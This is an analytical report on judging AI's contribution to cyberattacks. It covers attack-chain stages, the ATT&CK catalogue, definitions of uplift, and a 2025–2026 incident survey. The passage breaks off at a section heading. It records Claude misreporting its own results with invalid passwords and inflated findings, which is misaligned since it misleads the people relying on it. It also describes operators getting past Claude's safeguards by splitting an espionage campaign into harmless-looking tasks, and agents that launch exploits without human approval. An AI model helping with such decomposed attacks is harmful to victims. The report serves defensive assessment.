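# Automating known attack stages versus adding new capabilities: how AI misuse in cyberattacks is assessed

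## What are the stages of a cyberattack, and what counts as uplift?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or to disrupt it, without the owner's consent. Since language models became able to write working code, AI companies, government institutes and security researchers have tried to establish how much these models add to what attackers can already do. AI can carry out known attack steps faster, more cheaply or for people with less skill, or it can do something that no attacker could do before. The distinction matters because more of the same attacks calls for more of the same defences, but a new kind of attack may require defences that nobody has built yet. Most of the terms used to make this distinction come from how security analysts divide an intrusion into stages.

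### The attack chain

The standard way to divide a cyberattack into stages is the attack chain, which runs from studying a target to stealing data or causing damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, introduced it in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They adapted the military idea of a "kill chain" and drew on intrusions the company had seen between 2004 and 2010. The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service (the HSE), an ordinary ransomware case, illustrates their seven stages. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them.

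1. *Reconnaissance.* The attacker chooses and studies a target. For a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening or revealing something, this can mean little more than finding a working staff address.
2. *Weaponization.* The attacker packs malicious code into something a victim will accept, here a Microsoft Excel file. Hutchins and colleagues remark that attackers typically use an automated tool for this, so at least one stage was largely automatic long before language models.
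3. *Delivery.* The email went to a single HSE workstation on 16 March, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*.
4. *Exploitation.* The malicious code runs. An employee opened the file on 18 March. (Fooling a person counts as exploitation in this scheme, as does abusing a software flaw.)
5. *Installation.* The attacker makes the access last. On 25 March the intruders set up a mechanism that would survive a restart of the machine, as The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* recounts from the review that the HSE commissioned.
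6. *Command and control.* The infected machine calls out to a server that the attacker runs, and from then on a person can operate inside the network by hand. The law firm BLG (2022) reports that the intruders gained their foothold with known hacking tools. The HSE's antivirus software detected them in late March, but it was running in a monitoring mode and blocked nothing.
7. *Actions on objectives.* The attacker does what he came for. A criminal group called Conti entered the network on 7 May and spread from machine to machine. On 12 and 13 May the attacker browsed folders and opened files, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). On 14 May the ransomware went off.

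The actual attack did not follow the stages neatly. BLG thinks the people behind the phishing email could have sold their access to Conti, which would mean the group joined at stage six. Part of the spread in May, during stage seven, also relied on a software flaw, so the attack returned to exploitation. An attacker still has to succeed at every stage, so a defender can stop the attack at any of them. One independent hospital and the Department of Health acted on the alerts in May, forced password resets and stopped the same attackers, using the same tools, from deploying the ransomware on their systems. AI help at one stage is therefore worth little if the attacker gets stuck at another. Analysts use the term "bottleneck" for a stage whose cost, time or required skill limits how many attacks succeed.

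### The catalogue of known methods

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed scheme called ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes its two main levels. Tactics are the attacker's immediate goals, and techniques are how the attacker tries to achieve them. Below these are sub-techniques and then procedures, which are what a particular group did in a particular case.

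ATT&CK classifies the emailed Excel file under the tactic Initial Access and the technique Spearphishing Attachment, and the mechanism of 25 March under the tactic Persistence. It adds the most detail to the final week, which the seven-stage chain treats as a single stage. ATT&CK divides that week into Lateral Movement (spreading between machines), Discovery (looking around) and Impact (doing damage). MITRE added Impact in 2019, when targeted ransomware was on the rise. Tactics are labels that need not follow a fixed order, so ATT&CK can also describe an intruder who exploits a second flaw halfway through.

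This catalogue is a rough guide to what the world's attackers already know, but a technique missing from it is not necessarily new. The catalogue rests largely on publicly reported incidents, and Strom and colleagues concede that victims never report the vast majority of incidents publicly. The first public version, in 2015, held 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for business networks, and it adds techniques that involve AI, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. But much of the growth since 2015 comes from wider coverage and reorganization rather than new attack methods. MITRE extended the catalogue from Windows to other systems and to cloud services, and the April release in *Updates* (2026) split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two.

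Whether an attack counts as new depends on the level of description. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a popular web server that nobody knew about. The exploit is new, but the technique, breaking in through a public-facing application, has been in the catalogue for years. An AI system could find a hundred such flaws without adding a technique to the catalogue. So assessors need to specify whether "new" means a new goal, a new method, or a new instance of an old method.

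### Zero-days and n-days

A zero-day is a software flaw that someone finds or exploits before the software's maker has a fix. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that usually has a fix, but many systems have not yet installed it. The flaw that helped Conti spread through the HSE's network was an n-day.

N-day and zero-day attacks differ mainly in who finds the flaw. With an n-day, somebody else has already found and described it, and the attacker needs to turn the description into a working attack and find a victim who has not updated. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that finding a zero-day can take months of expert research. They argue that the need for such work has kept the most complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups.

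Zero-days matter somewhat less than their reputation suggests, though. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a zero-day changes one of the seven stages of an attack. A defender can still stop an intruder who uses a new exploit but reuses tools and servers the defender recognises. The attack described above crippled a national health service without a zero-day, using a deceptive email, known tools and an n-day.

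### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and links its steps. In the set-up that Rodriguez and colleagues describe, a controller gives the model a task, passes each command the model writes to a test machine, returns the result, and repeats this until the model succeeds or runs out of turns. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal this way, using tools over many steps and reacting to the results. Some scaffolds are little more than this loop, while others combine several models, extra reasoning components and human feedback. What an agent can do depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a claim that a model "cannot" carry out some attack applies only to the scaffolds that people have tried with it.

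Automated attacks are much older than AI agents. Computer worms spread by themselves decades ago, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) noted that autonomous software had been exploiting flaws for a long time. But a worm repeats a routine that its author fixed in advance. Hutchins and colleagues stressed that targeted intrusions needed a person at the keyboard once the connection was open, to read what came back and decide what to try next. An agent can take over that role. Autonomous use means that an agent chooses and executes attack steps with little or no human direction between them.

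### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker achieves with the tools already available. Its size depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

In an invented example, a novice with an AI agent breaks into 30 out of 100 poorly defended companies. The same novice would break into none with no tools, 3 with a search engine, 20 with free attack software and 50 with a hired professional. The agent's uplift per 100 attempts is therefore 30, 27, 10 or minus 20, depending on which of these it is compared with. Uplift can also come from saving money or time, or from attacking more targets. If the agent costs a hundredth as much as the professional, many criminals will prefer it even though it breaks into fewer companies.

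In the HSE case, the intruders used existing hacking tools, and Conti may have paid someone else to carry out the first five stages. ATT&CK's current edition lists 842 pieces of software used against business networks alone, including malware, ordinary system utilities and programs made for professional security testers. This suggests that a realistic baseline is an attacker who already has access to such tools and help. A comparison with an attacker who has neither exaggerates what AI adds.

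AI developers define the baseline for uplift slightly differently. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, quotes Amazon's definition, which counts help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Rodriguez and colleagues compare the time an AI system needs with the time humans or non-AI tools need. The two baselines may give similar results today, but they will diverge because publicly available tools now include older AI models, some of them free to download. Amazon's definition compares each new model with its predecessors, so a long run of small improvements might never register as much uplift at any one point. Measured against a non-AI baseline, total uplift keeps growing, but it reveals little about how much the newest model contributes. Either baseline is acceptable as long as anyone who quotes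 an uplift figure also states which one was used.

Assessors also have to choose whose uplift to count. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether the concern is many novices who each gain a little or a single actor who gains enough to carry out one very large attack. Results for the average user may be a poor guide to how much that single actor gains.

### Two kinds of uplift

Automation uplift comes from using AI to carry out known attack steps faster, more cheaply, more often or with less skill. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary of the DeepMind work, shortens this to "faster, cheaper, or easier". New-capability uplift comes from AI doing something that no attacker, or almost none, could do before.

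The distinction goes back at least to a 2018 report by Brundage and 25 other researchers from universities, think tanks and companies. They predicted that AI would expand existing threats, because a trained system can do a task more cheaply than a person and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of it. More people could then carry out a given attack, repeat it more often, and go after targets that were previously not worth the effort. They also predicted new threats, partly because AI might exceed human ability at some tasks and partly because attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to be aimed at AI systems.

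The expansion of existing threats is automation uplift, and attacks beyond human ability are new-capability uplift. The changed character of attacks is better understood as a result of these two than as a separate kind of help, as the paper's own reasoning suggests. Attackers used to choose between generic phishing, which is cheap but rarely works, and spear phishing, which works better but requires skilled labour to research each victim and tailor the message. If AI does the research and writing, attackers face less of a tradeoff, and well-targeted attacks become common without anyone inventing a new kind of attack.

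Some of the report's examples do not fit neatly under its headings. Mass spear phishing is listed under expanded threats, although the report calls it infeasible at the time of writing. Imitating a person's voice is listed under new threats on the grounds that most people cannot do it convincingly, but a good impressionist can. Widely available voice imitation would be a new ability for nearly every fraudster, even though a few people could already do it.

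So there are two questions here: whether this attacker could do it before, and whether attackers in general could. The grid below crosses them.

| | Many attackers could already do it | No attacker, or almost none, could do it |
|---|---|---|
| **This attacker could already do it** | An experienced ransomware gang has AI draft its phishing emails in an afternoon instead of a week. *Automation uplift.* | A rare state team that can already break into hardened systems through several zero-days has AI shorten the work. *Automation uplift for that team.* |
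| **This attacker could not do it** | A novice has an agent exploit an n-day and install ransomware. *Automation uplift, though the ability is new to the novice.* | Malware inside a network with no outside connection works out its own next steps, as a skilled intruder would at the keyboard. *New-capability uplift.* |

The lower left cell causes most of the confusion. A novice who could not break into a company last year now can, which is a dramatic change for him and his victims, but the world's stock of attack methods has not grown. The defences that work against an expert using an n-day also work against the novice, though they now have to stop more people. That increase in attackers can do more harm than a new method that only one group has, so misuse classed as "automation" is not necessarily minor.

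New-capability uplift is hard to identify because the words "almost none" are vague. If AI gave a novice a state team's method, that would count, because hardly anyone had the method before. But no source says how many groups can have an ability before it stops being rare, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Zero-days are hard to classify for the same reason. Every zero-day is unknown to the software's maker, but people have been finding them for decades. An AI system that finds a flaw a competent researcher would have found in a week has automated a known job, while one that finds flaws experts had missed after years of searching is more plausibly doing something new.

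DeepMind's 2025 list of risks uses terms that sound like the ones above but have different meanings. Rodriguez and colleagues name capability uplift, throughput uplift and novel risks from autonomous systems. Capability uplift here means better skills, which let more actors launch sophisticated attacks. Despite its name, it falls largely in the lower left cell and so is automation uplift in the sense used in this report. Throughput uplift, an increase in the scale and speed of attacks, is also automation uplift. The third category covers new threats from automated reconnaissance, automated social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines) and autonomous agents. It combines autonomy with new capability, though either can occur without the other. An agent that ran the whole HSE intrusion by itself, from the email to the encryption, would be highly autonomous but would use no method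 that Conti lacked. If an AI system found a class of flaw that no human researcher could find, and a human crew then exploited it, the system would add a new capability with hardly any autonomy.

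## What have attackers done with AI agents so far?

Almost all the public evidence about how attackers use AI agents comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and each kind of company sees only part of an attack. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but sees little of what then happened on the victim's network. A security firm investigating a break-in can see the network, but may have to guess which model the attacker used and whether a person was steering it. The incidents below are also ones that companies chose to publish, although Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers a wider range of users.

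### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of an agent carrying out most of the work in real intrusions. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

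The group had built a scaffold that split each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. Each task looked like ordinary security work on its own, and the operators misled Claude about its purpose. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, worked out which systems each password opened, and searched the stolen data for anything of intelligence value. It also documented its progress so that an operator could resume a campaign days later or pass it to a colleague. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues thought much of this work needed a person at the keyboard.

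People still chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to spread through a network, and decided which data to take. These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

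Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", but it does not define the unit of work, and the percentage depends heavily on the unit used. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter jobs, people supplied only about 3 to 5% of the working time in those two examples. But they made every decision that Anthropic identifies as a gate between phases. The 80–90% figure is therefore best read as a claim about labour, which is compatible with people keeping a good deal of control.

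Anthropic could confirm a handful of successful intrusions, a modest result for a campaign of this size, though it says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude's reports on its own work were also unreliable. They included passwords that did not work and publicly available information labelled as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic regards this unreliability as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

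The tools were mostly ordinary, open-source programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and attacking databases. The group itself built the software that connected Claude to them. That makes the campaign a fairly clear case of automation uplift. The new element was how many steps an agent could link together, and across how many targets at once, before it needed a person.

Outside security researchers were sceptical when the report came out. They complained mainly that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic also named no victims, so outsiders could not confirm any of the break-ins. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, and that attackers had long automated much of this work with conventional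 tools.

The point about conventional tools is correct, but it concerns how new the campaign was, and Anthropic says that the group's software aimed at integration "rather than novel capabilities". Anthropic reasonably treats several operations per second as proof that no person was directing each step, but an ordinary script can work at that speed too, so speed doesn't settle whether an agent was involved. Anthropic was able to see better evidence of an agent. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests it was analysing stolen material, and it chose later steps based on earlier results.

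If Anthropic had only wanted to advertise its model, it would probably have left out the findings the model invented and the low number of confirmed successes. Google, the FBI and several security firms have since described other attackers using agents for the same kinds of work, which makes Anthropic's general account much more believable than it was in November 2025. Anthropic is still the only source for the 80–90% figure and the attribution to China.

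### Firewalls, a zero-day and a phone that operates itself

In February 2026 Amazon described a less autonomous case. A criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to plan attacks on FortiGate firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and to write tools for the attacks. The attacker got in through weak passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, so the campaign needed no new flaw in the firewalls. A person ran the campaign and used AI for skills he apparently lacked. The case resembles the previous section's novice, who gains an ability that many other attackers already have.

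The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a quarterly report from the company's threat researchers, describes a stronger candidate for new capability. This was a zero-day exploit, the first in an attacker's hands that Google believes was developed with help from AI. Several criminal groups were working together and planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw before the planned attack, and thinks this may have prevented it.

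The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own rule for when to require the second check. Google argues that language models are well suited to finding such mistakes. Conventional automated testing looks mainly for crashes and dangerous handling of input, but this program ran as written, and finding the flaw required working out what the developer had intended. An attacker still needed a valid password to use the exploit.

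The script contained long teaching-style explanations, a very tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw. These features are typical of language models, so they are good evidence that a model wrote the script. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google nevertheless has "high confidence" that AI supported both finding the flaw and writing the script. We can learn little about agents from this case, because Google does not describe one working through the task by itself, and people planned the campaign and would have launched it.

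Criminals don't need to keep a zero-day secret for long to use it. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, explains that extortionists have to keep changing targets, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long. Their best option is to hit many victims quickly. AI help with writing exploits therefore fits how these groups already worked.

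Google's May report also covers PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones that the security company ESET had identified earlier. PROMPTSPY sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. The program can therefore navigate screens its author never saw, with no person directing it. It is much closer to an agent inside the victim's device than the zero-day was. But it depends on a connection to Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Google found no apps containing it in its official store, and Hultquist called similar malware "mostly experimental".

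Google reports that a suspected Chinese group used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, for reconnaissance and testing against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between scanning tools based on what they had found, and they tested whether suspected flaws were real. Google does not report that the group broke into either target.

### Credential theft in under six hours

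The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added a case in which an agent framework clearly produced results. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the break-in in the second quarter of the year. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker, who was probably after money, compromised an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign to collect other organisations' passwords and access keys. This took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials.

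The agents managed the scanning for vulnerable systems, fixed errors and kept changing the network addresses the traffic came from. The traffic looked legitimate because these addresses belonged to the first victim. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* notes that a person wrote the prompt and the instructions that started the system. The six hours also exclude the original break-in, which gave the attacker access to the cloud systems.

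In this case the AI built the attack as well as running it, which was new. In GTG-1002, a well-resourced group prepared a scaffold before using it on its targets, whereas this attacker, working alone, apparently went from a plan to a working operation in an afternoon. The methods were familiar. The evidence is better than for most cases because Mandiant investigated the compromised systems directly.

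Google's researchers also found an exposed server hosting "Recon", a framework that automated reconnaissance and the management of stolen credentials. The server held instruction files for agents and, soon afterwards, a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as keys for cloud and AI services.

A further campaign began around the time Google was preparing its September report. Attackers had chained two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software and used them as zero-days in late August. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that defenders using language models produced working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, believes its operators used language models to build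 their exploits. In one case the intruders had full administrative control of the victim's network within minutes. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* adds that models tested known flaws and compiled lists of targets. The number of victims makes this one of the more damaging cases, but the accounts are rather vague about how models and people divided the work.

In September Google still maintained that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

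### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

By the autumn an attacker no longer had to build a scaffold. Companies have long paid specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing, and programmers had begun to publish agent frameworks that automate it. In July 2026 a developer using the name "Autumn-27" released one of these, ARTEX, as free software. Attackers were using it by August. (In October the security company Symantec also captured a self-directed attack agent.)

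Shivam describes how ARTEX works in *ARTEX explained*. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in plain language. The framework divides the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which use existing security tools to examine the target, find weaknesses and try to exploit them. Each result affects what the agents try next. The operator can follow the work on a dashboard and step in. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator chooses which company's model to connect.

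In a 13 November alert about ARTEX, the FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the Bureau believes the tool lets small groups run several campaigns at once and lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. The attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined mostly used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek.

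The best-known attack came in October, through customers of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. News accounts differ on its extent. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments further down the supply chain. The FBI's statement, as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), mentions only "attempted authentication" against them, meaning that the attackers tried to sign in. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 actual break-ins. Microsoft attributed the attack to a group aligned with China.

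iAfrica lists three more cases:

- A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects had allegedly stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
- A Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine.

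By these counts, the attackers got into about 7% of the ConnectWise customers they tried and between 4 and 5% of Vapor Panda's targets. The true rates could be higher, since both victim counts are minimums. Attackers can tolerate low success rates when each extra attempt takes very few resources. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the greater reach of such campaigns will probably make up for any drop in success rates.

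The evidence on ARTEX is the strongest for any case so far, because a police force, the FBI and several competing companies encountered it separately. The number of installations is a less reliable guide to the amount of crime. Shivam reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of them publicly reachable at the time. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and Check Point could not count copies behind firewalls. The developer withdrew the original on 8 October, saying he had meant it for authorised testing, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating.

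It is also unclear how often ARTEX's operators intervened. They chose the targets and objectives, and the dashboard allowed them to do much more. They could have succeeded within three hours by giving the agents one instruction and leaving, or by correcting them every ten minutes.

Google found attackers using several similar frameworks. One attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes how CAIRN's agents observe their surroundings, assess the information they have, choose an action and carry it out. Another attacker customised PentAGI and used it between late August and early October to scan organisations across Asia for flaws. Google's findings in both cases concern particular steps of an operation, and the published accounts of the PentAGI case describe only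 reconnaissance and scanning.

### What exploit_agent automated

Google's position on autonomous attacks changed on 16 November, when it published an edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) with the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The main evidence was another server that its owner had left exposed. It hosted a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, some of them running locally and some belonging to leading AI companies. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) and Riley, the framework automated four steps:

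1. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after their makers announced a security fix.
2. It used the differences to identify the flaw that the fix had probably removed.
3. It drafted an exploit for that flaw.
4. It ran the exploit, without asking a person for approval.

Google calls this the first time it has seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". "Discovery" here means that exploit_agent used a published fix to work out a flaw the software's maker had already found, as skilled people have done for years. The framework therefore produced attacks on n-days. It covered the stages of the attack chain from weaponization to exploitation, and the research that comes before them.

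The same server held scripts for what an intruder does after getting in, such as exploring the network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give an attacker lasting control of a web server. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers. The published accounts describe these scripts as available to the operator, and do not establish that the agents decided when to use them. Somebody also set up the system and gave it access to the models. Data on the server suggests the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person probably chose the kind of victim too.

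Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion, but the words he quotes from Google cover only discovery and exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge in the coming months, which suggests Google doesn't think this attack was one.

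Google's claims about what exploit_agent achieved are also less well supported than its claims about how it worked. Vanderlee told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to find a vulnerability, write the exploit code and exploit the flaw "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The server held stolen data, so somebody had certainly broken in somewhere. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google has not said how many organisations the operator attacked, and has not explicitly tied any of the stolen data to an exploit the framework wrote. A comment in the configuration file called the system a "pilot", which may mean its owner was still trying it out.

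It is also unknown how often its exploits worked, and many may have failed. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, many of them probably written by AI. A system that launches its own exploits has an advantage over the people who posted those, because it can detect whether an attempt succeeded.

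Nine months earlier, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had found that autonomous attacks "remain limited". In February the leading public example was GTG-1002, in which people approved every major step. Google's example in November was a system that needed no approval for one sequence of steps and had an unknown number of victims. (The July break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own agents during a test, with no attacker directing them.) The report's finding was probably still true in November if "limited" means that agents rarely carry out an attack from choosing a target to stealing data with nobody involved, but ARTEX had made it out of date if "limited" means that attackers make little use of agents that choose their own next steps.

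Sources differ on what kind of attack pipeline Google said in September it had not yet seen. Riley takes the statement to cover autonomous attack pipelines in general, and Help Net Security's quotation from it supports him. Diario TI's *Google detecta agentes de IA capaces de automatizar el robo masivo* describes it as being about pipelines that find and exploit zero-days. On that narrower reading, Google had still not seen such a pipeline in November, because exploit_agent worked on flaws that already had fixes.

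In its November report, Google writes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gives stolen passwords and unpatched systems as examples. Google is concerned about the speed and scale at which agents can exploit these familiar weaknesses. It also finds that these frameworks currently give up stealth for speed and leave many traces that defenders can notice. On the evidence so far, attackers have used agents almost entirely for automation uplift. The zero-day from May is the most plausible exception, but it is also the case in which the agent's role is least certain.

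| Case and date of report | What AI did | What people did | Known result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Most of the work from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data | Chose targets; approved exploitation, use of passwords and removal of data | A handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic's own records; no named victims or published traces |
| FortiGate firewalls, February 2026 | Helped plan attacks and write tools | Ran the campaign | Access to firewalls with weak passwords | Amazon's account |
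| Criminal zero-day, May 2026 | Wrote the exploit and probably helped find the flaw | Planned a mass attack | Google may have stopped it before use | Style of the code; strong for the writing, weaker for the discovery |
| PROMPTSPY, May 2026 | Read the phone's screen and chose taps and swipes | Set the goals and controlled the malware | No known large-scale use | Analysis of the program itself |
| Six-hour credential theft, September 2026 | Helped plan and build the campaign; ran scanning and fixed errors | Obtained the first foothold; wrote the prompt and instructions | Thousands of stolen credentials | Mandiant's investigation of the break-in |
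| PaperCut campaign, November 2026 | Tested flaws, listed targets and probably built exploits | Division of labour unclear | Hundreds of organisations hit | Outside monitoring; AI's part partly inferred |
| ARTEX, October and November 2026 | Reconnaissance, exploitation and later stages | Set targets and objectives; could intervene at any time | At least 162 ConnectWise customers compromised; data on about 67,000 people exposed in South Korea | FBI, police and several companies |
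| CAIRN and PentAGI, November 2026 | Particular steps of an intrusion (CAIRN); scanning (PentAGI) | Chose targets; other decisions unclear | One aerospace intrusion; scans across Asia | Google's observations |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Compared code, identified n-days, wrote exploits and launched them | Set up the system and probably chose the kind of victim | Stolen data on the server, with no proven link to a generated exploit | Contents of an exposed server; no victim count |

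## How does automating known stages change what an attacker can do?

Skilled people could already do nearly everything that attackers have delegated to AI agents so far. Automation can still change how many attacks a group runs, how often they succeed, which victims are worth the effort, and whether an attack happens before the flaw it exploits is fixed. Each effect can be estimated with fairly simple arithmetic.

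### Human labour

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a crew puts 100 hours of human work into each intrusion. If an agent takes over 80 of those hours without using any of the crew's time, 20 hours remain, so the crew can run five intrusions in the time one used to take. If the agent takes over 90 hours, the crew can run ten. In general, automating a share *p* of the work multiplies throughput by at most 1/(1−*p*). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job they can share, so the rest of the job limits the speedup.

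Under this formula, each additional percent of work automated raises throughput by more than the one before. Automating the first half of the work doubles throughput, and so does going from 90% to 95%. An attacker may therefore gain more by dropping one approval step than by automating an extra stage. This is one reason to pay attention to exploit_agent, which launched exploits without waiting for a person. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% for the GTG-1002 campaign would mean five to ten times the throughput if it referred to human hours saved, but it is unclear whether it did.

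Assuming that the automated stages take none of the crew's time is also generous, because agents make mistakes and somebody has to check their work. If checking takes ten hours per intrusion, the crew in the example spends 30 hours instead of 20, and the gain falls from 5 times to 3.3. Checking reduces the gain more when more of the work is automated. With 90% automated, the same ten hours cut the gain from 10 times to 5.

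Some hours of work require skills that others don't, but the formula treats them all as interchangeable. If the remaining 20 hours all belong to the one member who can write exploits, recruiting more beginners won't make the crew faster. If the agent replaces that member instead, a crew that never had an exploit writer can attempt the intrusion. A multiplier can't measure that change because the crew couldn't attempt any such intrusions before.

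The gains that investigators reported in early 2026 came mostly from doing known tasks more efficiently. In February, Google described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and writing malware. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarizes Google's September findings, also attributes the current advantage to efficiency, since operators spend less time on repeated research and coding.

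### Reliability

An attack has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of failure grows with the number of stages. In a hypothetical ten-stage attack, an agent that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time completes the whole attack only 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% per stage, it completes the attack 90% of the time. Testing a single stage would show a modest improvement, but the agent would complete 2.6 times as many attacks without help.

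This calculation assumes that stages fail independently and that the agent gets one try at each. If the agent notices that a stage has failed and tries again with the same 90% chance, it fails twice only 1% of the time, so allowing one retry per stage raises the overall success rate from 35% to 90%. But the second attempt has to differ from the first. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from around the start of 2025, it often got stuck in loops, trying minor variations on an approach that did not work. It also made simple errors in commands, such as inventing parameters, and these errors hurt its performance most in tasks with many steps.

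The model's scores in that test look roughly as they would if the chance of failure compounded with each step. It solved four of the eight easy challenges but only four of the 28 medium ones (14%), which required several steps. An agent that completes each step half the time would complete three in a row about 13% of the time. The match could be a coincidence, since the steps in the medium challenges may also have been harder. Models have improved a great deal since then. In the six-hour credential theft that Mandiant investigated in 2026, the agents corrected errors as they went, which an agent must do for retrying to help.

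How much reliability matters depends on what the attacker wants. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that hallucinations, which make language models awkward to use in safety-critical work, are only a minor nuisance to a criminal. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the flaw does not exist, the criminal loses only 10% of the value. That is right for a single step, but if an attack had ten steps and each failed 10% of the time, about 65% of attempts would fail. A criminal with 1,000 interchangeable targets would still have about 350 victims, whereas a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry would have a 65% chance of failing and might alert the ministry.

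### Which targets are worth attacking

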